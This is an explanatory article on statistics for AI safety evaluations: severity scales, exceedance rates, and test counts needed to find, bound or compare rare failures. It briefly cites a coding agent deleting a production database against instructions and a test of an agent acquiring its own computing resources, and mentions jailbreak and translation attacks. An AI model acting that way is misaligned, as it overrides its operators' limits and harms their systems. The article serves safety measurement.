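# Reporting AI evaluation results by severity, and the sample sizes needed to detect rare severe failures

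## What a failure rate leaves out

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. Governments, outside testers and companies choosing between products also run them. An evaluation can produce thousands of answers, or long records of a model at work, which the evaluator then has to summarize. According to NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluators often report one metric, the proportion of correct outputs. In safety evaluations, they usually report the proportion of failures instead.

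Either number counts every failure equally, regardless of how bad it was. If the test was small, the worst failures the model is capable of may also never have occurred in it. Both problems result from how the number is produced.

### How an evaluation becomes a number

The evaluator begins with a set of tasks, such as exam questions, requests for advice, or jobs for an agent (a model that can act through software tools). The model attempts each task once or several times. Because it picks its words partly at random, it can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A grader then judges each output. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the output with an answer key, or another language model. If a task has many acceptable answers, the grader often uses a rubric, a list of scoring levels with the criteria for each. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,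 Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

Evaluators then average the results, so a model that fails k of n tasks has a failure rate of k/n. When the tasks are attempts to make the model do something harmful, such as giving instructions for a bomb, this fraction is called the attack success rate. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, calls it the most widely used safety metric. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and found the metric in 66 of them.

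AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has an official test of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A group of language models labels every response as violating or nonviolating. The score is the percentage of violating responses, which is then converted into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or less. The other four grades depend on how the score compares with that of a reference system, which the consortium builds from the two best-scoring small, openly available models.

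A system can therefore get the top grade with a dozen violating responses out of 12,000, whatever those responses contained. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences are, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record severity. They list a graded judgement as one possible improvement. They used the simple version because they wanted a single grade that would help people without technical training decide whether to buy or release a system.

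### Severity, frequency and category

Severity is how bad a failure is, frequency is how often failures happen, and category is what kind of harm they do. AILuminate reports frequency by category, with a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade. This helps a company whose product carries one particular hazard. But the grades don't show severity, because exposing one person's home address and exposing a thousand people's bank logins are both privacy violations and belong in the same category.

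An AI agent's failures can vary widely in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from an agent deleting files. It cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The same group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) says that standard accuracy metrics "treat all failures as equivalent" and asks that evaluators also report worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity.

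Doing so requires a severity scale, an ordered set of levels that grades how bad a failure was. The levels can be verbal (minor, serious, severe) or numerical, and OpenAI uses such a scale in its own reporting. With a scale in hand, an evaluator can compute the exceedance rate, the share of tasks whose outcome is at or above a given level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, give the formal version. Let r(y) be the severity of a response y, and let τ (tau) be a threshold. The exceedance probability is then

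p(τ) = P[ r(y) ≥ τ ],

where the probability runs over prompts from a stated distribution. In their experiments severity is something a computer can count, such as the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response that goes on far too long. The distribution matters as much as the threshold. The same model can have a high p(τ) on one population of prompts and a low one on another, so the figure describes a model and a set of prompts together.

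An ordinary failure rate is already an exceedance rate, with the threshold fixed at one level and often left unstated. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, an attack counts as successful only if the judge rates its severity 2 or higher. Wan and colleagues measured how much the threshold can matter by having a language model score the harmfulness of 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. Counting every response that scored 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. So about seven in ten of the successes under the looser rule had scored 3 or 4.

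The effect of moving the cutoff depends on how a judge spreads its scores. A second judge, which scored from 0 to 10, put nearly all responses at one end or the other, so moving its cutoff only varied the rate between 5.6% and 6.2%. Graders also disagree for reasons mostly unrelated to cutoffs. Across eight automated graders, the attack success rate on the same responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, partly because some counted any answer short of a refusal as a success while others looked for unsafe content. Severity scales have the same problems, so they add information only to the extent that graders can place failures on them consistently.

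### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same 10,000 tasks, and each model fails 100 of them. Of A's failures, 95 are minor, 4 are serious and 1 is severe. Of B's, 70 are minor, 20 are serious and 10 are severe. Both models have a failure rate of 1%, so a report with only that number would present them as equal. Their exceedance rates are as follows.

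| Severity level | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 100 tasks (1%) | 100 tasks (1%) | the same |
| Serious or worse | 5 tasks (0.05%) | 30 tasks (0.3%) | 6 times |
| Severe | 1 task (0.01%) | 10 tasks (0.1%) | 10 times |

The failure rates in the top row are equal. The difference appears only in the lower rows, where the counts are small. A had one severe failure but could easily have had none or three on a different sample of tasks, so the tenfold ratio in the last row is much less certain than the equality in the first.

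The same results can also be reported as quantiles. Unlike an exceedance rate, which gives the share of tasks for a chosen severity level, a quantile gives the severity level that a chosen share of outcomes does not exceed. When each model's 10,000 outcomes are sorted from best to worst, the 99.8th percentile is the 9,980th outcome, which is a minor failure for A and a serious one for B. The 98th percentile is a success for both models, so, like the failure rate, it does not distinguish them.

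One can also combine severity and frequency into a single figure. Rabanser and colleagues do this for agents by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. With those weights, B in the example comes out about 1.4 times as risky as A, but with weights of 1, 10 and 100 it comes out about 5.4 times as risky. The test results can't determine which weights are right. Rabanser and colleagues also keep their safety score out of the overall reliability average, because averaging would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% look fine.

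### Why rare failures matter at scale

A severe failure in one task out of 10,000 may sound negligible, and for a model that handles a few hundred tasks a year it might be. Widely used models handle vastly more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure per use:

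expected failures = Q × p.

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one a day at a million uses a day and a thousand a day at a billion.

An average of one failure a day still leaves many days with none. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure among Q uses is 1 − (1 − p)^Q. For a million uses a day and a failure rate p of one in a million, this is about 63%, so more than a third of days have no failures, while others have two or three. Angell and colleagues treat this formula and Q × p as interchangeable when they work this example, but the two agree only when Q × p is well below 1. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) presents Q × p as a first-order approximation that assumes independent uses and fixed conditions. If uses are not independent, the average number of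 failures is still Q × p, provided p is the right average over real use, but the failures can cluster. If one popular prompt template triggers the failure, a month with none might precede a day with thirty.

If real tasks resembled the test and the measured rates were exact, models A and B would each fail about 10,000 times a day at a million daily uses. About 100 of A's failures would be severe, compared with about 1,000 of B's.

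The same arithmetic explains why testers miss such failures. A 10,000-task test has only about a 1% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. Even if a test of 10,000 independent tasks produces no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, by a shortcut known as the rule of three.

A model can also fail so rarely on a given task that a single attempt misses the failure. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without any special trick to get around the training. When each model gave only its single most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random attempts per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4 the figures were 1% and 27.1%.

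These results depend heavily on the grader, a language model that scored answers from 0 to 1, with 0.75 or higher counted as harmful. Even if every answer were safe, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. False alarms too infrequent to noticeably change an ordinary failure rate can outnumber real failures when those are rare.

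NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only some of the questions in that population. The questions people ask a model after release may come from yet another population.

### Where evaluators disagree

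Evaluators can report severity in several defensible ways. They can publish one overall failure rate, which is easy to compare and needs the fewest judgements about harm. They can also publish an exceedance rate for each severity level, or summarize the worst outcomes in one figure, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a stated worst share of outcomes.

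The other decision is how to learn about severe failures that are too rare to appear reliably in an ordinary test set. Plain sampling runs more tests that resemble real use. OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, which reruns recorded real tasks with a new model, but Eshra and colleagues object that this approach loses resolution once failures become rare enough. Targeted sampling concentrates tests where failures are likely and then corrects for that bias. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results to estimate the original's failure rate. Extrapolation uses the pattern of near-failures in a small test to forecast the worst outcome in a large deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) aims to make these forecasts more accurate by changing how models are trained. Others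 hold that no feasible amount of testing can rule out rare severe failures, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether a model's average score and minor failures predict its severe failures, and whether test tasks resemble the ways people later use the model.

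## How many tests it takes to find, bound or compare a rare failure

Plain sampling, targeted sampling and extrapolation all rely on a few sample-size formulas or try to improve on them. The simplest formulas assume that every test fails with the same probability p, that no test affects another, and that the grader always recognizes a failure. Real evaluations depart from all of these assumptions, and even a grader with a low error rate can make more errors than there are rare failures. Evaluators should usually expect to need more tests than the formulas give.

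### Finding at least one failure

The chance of at least one failure in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated uses of a model. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the evaluator needs (1 − p)^n, the chance that every test passes, to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 tests, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests.

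Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact requirements as 299, 2,995 and 29,956 tests for failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, then applies the formula to public test suites. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and a 73% chance of passing all 313 in StrongREJECT.

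### Bounding the rate after no failures, or a few

An evaluator who has seen no failures in n tests has the opposite problem, since n is now fixed and p is unknown. The 95% upper bound is the highest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. It comes from solving the same equation for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Zero failures in 520 tests gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. If many evaluators calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

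A developer might decide to release a model only if it passes 299 tests without a failure, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. This rule rejects many models whose true failure rate is below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit. If the developer allowed one failure, it would need about 473 tests to support the same 1% bound.

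For any number of failures k, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

Statisticians call the result exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell-curve approximation. Software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so has a higher top end. When n is large, the results are close to these:

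| Failures seen | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n | 0 to 3.7/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n | 0.03/n to 5.6/n |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n | 0.24/n to 7.2/n |
| 4 | 4/n | 9.2/n | 1.1/n to 10.2/n |
| 10 | 10/n | 17.0/n | 4.8/n to 18.4/n |

The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, an estimated rate of 1.2%. Kaur gives the exact two-sided interval as 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper bound is about nine times the lower.

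The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when a test finds no failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, has the same problem because every resample also has zero failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on pass/fail samples of 15 to 100 items. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which should have contained the true rate 95% of the time, did so about 83% of the time, and 17% in the worst setting. Two other standard methods, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, averaged about 95% but fell to about 90% in their worst settings. Clopper-Pearson intervals are somewhat wide, but their coverage never falls below 95%, which makes them a sensible choice for a safety claim.

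*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exact intervals also jump when a new failure occurs. After 999 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.30%, and a failure on the next test raises it to 0.47%.

A test run with no failures can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without showing that the model has improved. Suppose the old model's failure rate was 1 in 1,000 and the developer hopes the new one's is half that. Kaur calculates that 520 tests with no failures are 0.77 times as likely at the old rate as at half that rate. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two rates would lower the probability of the old rate only from 50% to about 44%.

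Severe outcomes that take several steps raise another problem, because evaluators often test each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must pass a series of milestones to do something dangerous, such as acquiring its own computing resources. In their example, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in testing, which can't be verified from the test results.

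### Measuring a rate and comparing two models

An upper bound may be enough for a release decision, but other decisions require an estimate of the rate itself. The standard error of a failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this is close to 1/√(np) when p is small, and np is the expected number of failures. The relative precision therefore depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, whatever the number of tests. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, the calculation is

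1.96/√k = 0.20, so k = (1.96/0.20)² ≈ 96 failures.

Estimating a rare failure rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 failures, or about 96/p tests. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 384 failures, and to within 50% takes about 15.

Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both. Let p₁ be the old model's rate and p₂ the new one's. The evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The usual formula for the number of tests per model is

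n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. If the new model halves a small failure rate p, the bracket is about 1.5p and the denominator is 0.25p², so their ratio is about 6/p. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the evaluator needs about 47/p tests per model. In a test that size, the old model would fail about 47 times and the new one about 24 times.

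The table gives approximate sizes for all four purposes. At 1 in 100 they are slightly high, by about 1% at most.

| Purpose | Formula | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find: 95% chance of at least one failure | 3/p | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Bound: upper bound of p after no failures | 3/p | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Measure: rate to within 20% | 96/p | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 | 96 million |
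| Compare: show that a new model halves p (tests per model) | 47/p | 4,700 | 47,000 | 470,000 | 47 million |

Every tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the number of tests needed by ten. The same arithmetic is used to estimate how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. Importance sampling is intended to avoid this scaling.

Published test suites are often far too small for comparing models' failure rates. Kaur's exact figure for detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% is 4,670 prompts per model. Eight widely used suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that reduction. The same suites work better for bounding a failure rate, and seven of the eight have enough prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1%.

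The number of tests needed also depends on the size of the improvement. Detecting a 20% reduction in the failure rate takes about 350/p tests per model, while detecting a tenfold reduction takes only about 11/p. The second figure is rough because the new model would be expected to fail only about once in that many tests.

Giving both models the same tasks can also reduce the number of tasks needed. If the new model fails only on tasks that the old one also failed, a paired comparison needs about 16/p tasks instead of 47/p to detect a halving of the failure rate. If the two models fail on unrelated tasks, pairing makes almost no difference.

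### What a severity breakdown costs

Suppose 1% of tasks fail and 1% of those failures are severe, so one task in 10,000 fails severely. Finding a failure of any kind takes about 300 tests, but finding a severe one takes about 30,000. The multiplier is one divided by the severe share of failures, here 100, and it also applies to the other rows of the table. For example, showing that a new model fails half as often as the old one takes about 4,700 tests per model, or about 470,000 if only severe failures count.

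Large differences are easier to detect. In the earlier example, models A and B each failed 100 of 10,000 tasks, but A had 1 severe failure and B had 10. If the two models had the same severe failure rate, each of the 11 severe failures would be equally likely to come from either one, like 11 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 11) / 2^11 = 24/2,048 ≈ 0.012.

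The evidence that B is worse therefore passes the usual 5% test, but it gives little idea of how much worse, since an exact 95% interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's runs from about 1.4 to more than 400. The result would also fail the test if the grader had confused the two models on just one response, because a 9 to 2 split gives a p-value of 0.065.

The difference is clearer among failures that were serious or worse. A had 5 and B had 30, and a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.00002 if the rates were equal. The ratio of 6 is smaller than the ratio of 10 among severe failures, but it is based on three times as many failures.

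### When tests are not independent

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and none of them is a failure. Treating these as 10,000 independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if the model either always passes or always fails a given prompt, the 99 extra answers to each prompt add no information, so the evaluator has effectively run 100 tests and the upper bound is about 3%.

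Real models are somewhere in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each with different random settings. For 68% of the requests, the grader put all 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers in the same category (refused, partly complied or complied). The unstable requests clustered by subject. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers were in the same category for 89% of the requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the requests about self-harm.

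The intraclass correlation r measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between groups, in this case between prompts. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose each group has m answers, each with variance σ². Any two answers in the same group have a covariance of rσ², so the variance of the group's total is

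mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The term in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. It is the ratio of the variance to what the variance would be if the tests were independent. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the width of a confidence interval by the square root of the design effect corrects the interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

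*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, sampled about 20 answers per prompt and measured an r of 0.258. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. With the same r, 100 answers to each of 100 prompts would have a design effect of 26.5 and be equivalent to about 377 independent answers. More answers per prompt would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by r, which is 388 for 100 prompts. Repeated grading is limited in the same way. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found, on one benchmark, that ten ratings of the same item by the same language model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

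The design effect corrects a variance, so it's only a rough guide when there are no failures. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In the example of 100 clean answers to each of 100 prompts, with r at 0.258, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.28%, compared with 0.8% using the effective sample size and 0.03% ignoring the dependence.

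Prompts can also be related to each other, since many benchmarks include dozens of questions written from one template or many tasks taken from one software project. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how this affects scores on grade-school math problems, using templates that keep a problem's structure and change details such as its numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

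The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as without clustering, but the measured one was about 3.5 times as large. The formula underestimated the increase because Qiu drew the 100 templates from a limited pool, which made the unclustered score unusually precise. A version that accounted for the size of the pool predicted the increase almost exactly.

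Software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 code repositories, had a much lower correlation of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu could predict this from the public results of ten earlier systems, so an evaluator can sometimes estimate the design effect before running a test. This is harder for rare failures, because a pilot with two or three failures provides little evidence about whether they cluster.

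A small correlation can matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation across pairs was 0.001, which gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the comparison needs nearly twice as many questions. The highest correlation, 0.036, gives a design effect of about 32.

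Whether to apply the correction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The 10,000 answers are plenty of evidence about accuracy on those 100 prompts (benchmark accuracy), but the 100 prompts are a weak sample for estimating accuracy on all the prompts people might write (generalized accuracy). According to NIST, the usual standard error makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between questions even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the usual interval across questions is valid, and running more trials per question can narrow it. NIST also recommends a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, though it needs more assumptions.

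An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to learn about a wider population of prompts should usually test more prompts and sample fewer answers to each. Repeated sampling is the right design for finding out what a model might do over thousands of attempts at one request.

Reports also need to specify what counts as one test. The Claude 2 developers sampled five answers per prompt but counted harmful cases by prompt, so Kaur could not calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience. By Kaur's count, an expert who attacks a model with 100 prompts, choosing each one after seeing the last answer, has run one test. A second test would require someone to start again without using what the first attempt revealed.

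### Stopping early

The rule of three still holds if an evaluator stops partway through a planned run of tests, as long as all n tests so far have passed. For a model with true failure rate p, the bound 3/n is too low only if the model passes more than about 3/p tests in a row, which happens 5% of the time. Decision Science News's *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* checked this by simulating a production line with rare defects. The interval from 0 to 3/n contained the true defect rate 95% of the time when testing stopped just before the first defect, and more than 99.7% of the time when it stopped halfway to the first defect.

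The plan matters more once a failure has appeared. Suppose the first failure comes on test 1,000. An evaluator who had planned to stop at the first failure gets an upper bound of 0.30% from the 999 failure-free tests before it. One who had planned exactly 1,000 tests gets 0.47%. If no one recorded the plan, the higher figure is safer. *First time seeing a rare event* applies a Bayesian method to the same situation and gives a range of about 0.1/n to 4.7/n.

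Stopping at the first failure also distorts the estimated rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, estimating it as 1 divided by the number of tests run gives an average about seven times too high, because an occasional early failure produces a very high estimate. Continuing until a larger, fixed number of failures is much more accurate. An evaluator who stops after about 96 failures can estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, however rare the failures are, but can't know in advance how many tests that will take.

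Restarting the count after a failure is more dangerous than stopping. Suppose a developer runs 299 tests, sees a failure, adjusts the model and runs 299 new tests, repeating this until a run has no failures. If the adjustments do nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1%, each run has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of a clean run within ten attempts is 40%. Reporting only the last run, with an upper bound of 1% at 95% confidence, would greatly overstate the confidence. The developer should also report how many runs came before it.

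Checking a comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. If an evaluator compares two equally safe models at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. To keep it at 5%, the evaluator can fix the number of tests in advance or require stronger evidence at each check.

### Testing many severity levels at once

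When a report gives a separate failure rate for each severity level, each rate is another chance to be wrong. If an evaluator calculates 20 independent upper bounds at 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of bounds, so each of the 20 would use 0.25% instead of 5%.

Correcting for multiple claims raises the upper bound surprisingly little when a test finds no failures. With c claims, the 3 in the rule of three becomes ln(c/0.05), which is about 4.6 for 5 claims and 7.1 for 60. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, so bounding five severity levels per hazard would involve 60 claims, and the upper bound for a level with no failures would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Splitting the test by hazard raises the bound more, since all 12,000 prompts together could give a bound of 0.025%.

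Any severe failure also counts as "minor or worse", so an upper bound on the rate of "minor or worse" failures also applies to the rate at each higher severity level. If a model has no failures on a set of tests, one bound covers every severity level and needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Correcting for multiple comparisons adds more tests when the goal is to compare failure rates. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful actions through software tools, made 18 planned comparisons and therefore lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0028. By the formula above, this raises the number of tests needed to detect a halving of the failure rate from 47/p per model to about 88/p. With about 252 tests per model and condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 percentage points,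 far larger than any difference between rare failure rates.

In the comparison of models A and B, the p-value for severe failures was 0.012. This is below the corrected threshold for three severity levels (0.017) but above the threshold for five (0.01), so whether the difference is significant depends on how many levels the evaluators use. They therefore need to choose the levels before they see the results.

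They can avoid the correction by also choosing an order in advance, testing each level at the full 5%, and stopping at the first one that shows no significant difference. If they start with severe failures, they find significant differences in both the severe and the "serious or worse" rates before they reach the overall rate, where the models are equal. Starting with the overall rate would make them stop immediately and miss both differences.

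### What current guidance covers

As recently as 2024, developers commonly reported benchmark scores without error bars and treated the highest one as the best. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks and asked for comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims carefully (Smith 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

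*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the international network NAAIMES, advises evaluators to use power analysis and to weigh the number of test items and repeated trials against their budget. But it excludes red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Much of the work on rare severe failures falls into those categories.

Kaur proposes a more specific template for tests that find no harm. It includes the exact numbers of failures and tests, the number of answers per prompt, the intraclass correlation, an exact upper bound, a bound adjusted for clustering, and the smallest difference the evaluator decided in advance to look for. Developers already have most of these figures when they finish a test. But in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of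 both harmful cases and tests, and none that gave the information needed to correct for dependence.

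## The case for one overall failure rate

Some evaluators prefer to publish one failure rate that counts every failure equally, even if they think some failures are worse than others. They argue that an ordinary test measures the overall rate well but the rate of severe failures badly, so a severity breakdown adds several unreliable numbers to a reliable one.

### Pooling gives enough failures to compare models

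A test with 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's, is more than large enough to show that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. But if one failure in 100 is severe, the same test is far too small to show that the severe rate has halved, because we would expect only about two severe failures from both models combined.

Splitting the results by category has a similar drawback. MLCommons also runs a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Its text version starts from 1,200 prompts across 12 categories, an average of 100 each. If a model has no failures in one category, the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 12 times as high as the bound for a model with no failures on the whole set.

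The overall failure rate is a useful guide to severe failures only if severe and minor failures rise and fall together. If a new model made half as many minor failures as the old one and just as many severe ones, its overall rate would still drop by almost half, because severe failures are rare.

### One line to draw and one number to publish

Pass-or-fail grading requires one boundary, between acceptable and unacceptable answers, while a five-level scale requires four, plus weights to combine the levels into one figure.

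HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 to compare automated attacks on models, recorded only whether each answer showed the harmful behaviour. For most requests, a language model trained as a classifier was used to check this. The requests ranged from reproducing copyrighted text to making chemical weapons, and every success counted equally towards the score, the attack success rate.

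AILuminate is also pass-or-fail, and MLCommons kept the same grading rubric for its jailbreak benchmark. Testers measure a system's performance on ordinary prompts, then measure it again while attacking the system with publicly known jailbreaks. MLCommons reports the difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap, for each hazard and overall. All 39 models did worse under attack. The gap shows how much more often a system fails under attack, but not whether the additional failures are trivial or dangerous.

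A single failure rate is also hard to present selectively. A developer with separate rates for five severity levels and 12 hazards has 60 figures and can put the most flattering ones in the headline. Reporting one rate prevents this, though the developer may still be able to choose the prompts, the grader and the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate harmful requests into less widely used languages. The attack success rate was 96.0% when a program only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers' content. On one model, many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English.

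A single rate therefore protects against selective reporting only if someone other than the developer fixes the test in advance. MLCommons does this for AILuminate. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it keeps the official prompts and the makeup of the grader secret. Developers may not advertise a result for a system that differs from the one tested, and MLCommons can permanently ban those who break the rules.

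### Graders and severity

The main argument for reporting one overall failure rate is that it is harder to grade how severe a failure is than whether one occurred. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, measured both kinds of judgement on the same answers. They wrote 300 harmful questions, each with four harmful answer options and no option to refuse, and put them to 14 models in Chinese and English. They used seven prompt formats, ranging from the bare question to a multiple-choice question that also requested an explanation, a procedure and a better method. The format had a large effect. GPT-4o's attack success rate in Chinese was 1.0% on the bare questions and 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain why.

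An answer counted as a successful attack if it gave harmful help, or if it chose or justified a harmful option with more than just the option's letter. A severe answer also had to contain executable steps, concrete procedures or information that made the harm substantially easier. GPT-4o graded the answers. To check its grades, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The sample was balanced across the two languages and five kinds of harm, with extra answers from the three most demanding formats.

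The researchers measured their agreement with each other using kappa, which corrects for chance. If p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). It is 0 when the graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on every answer.

| Measure | Any successful attack | Severe attack |
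|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people (kappa) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Model grader's accuracy | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Share of the model grader's flags that people confirmed | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Share of real cases that the model grader flagged | 96.8% | 93.1% |

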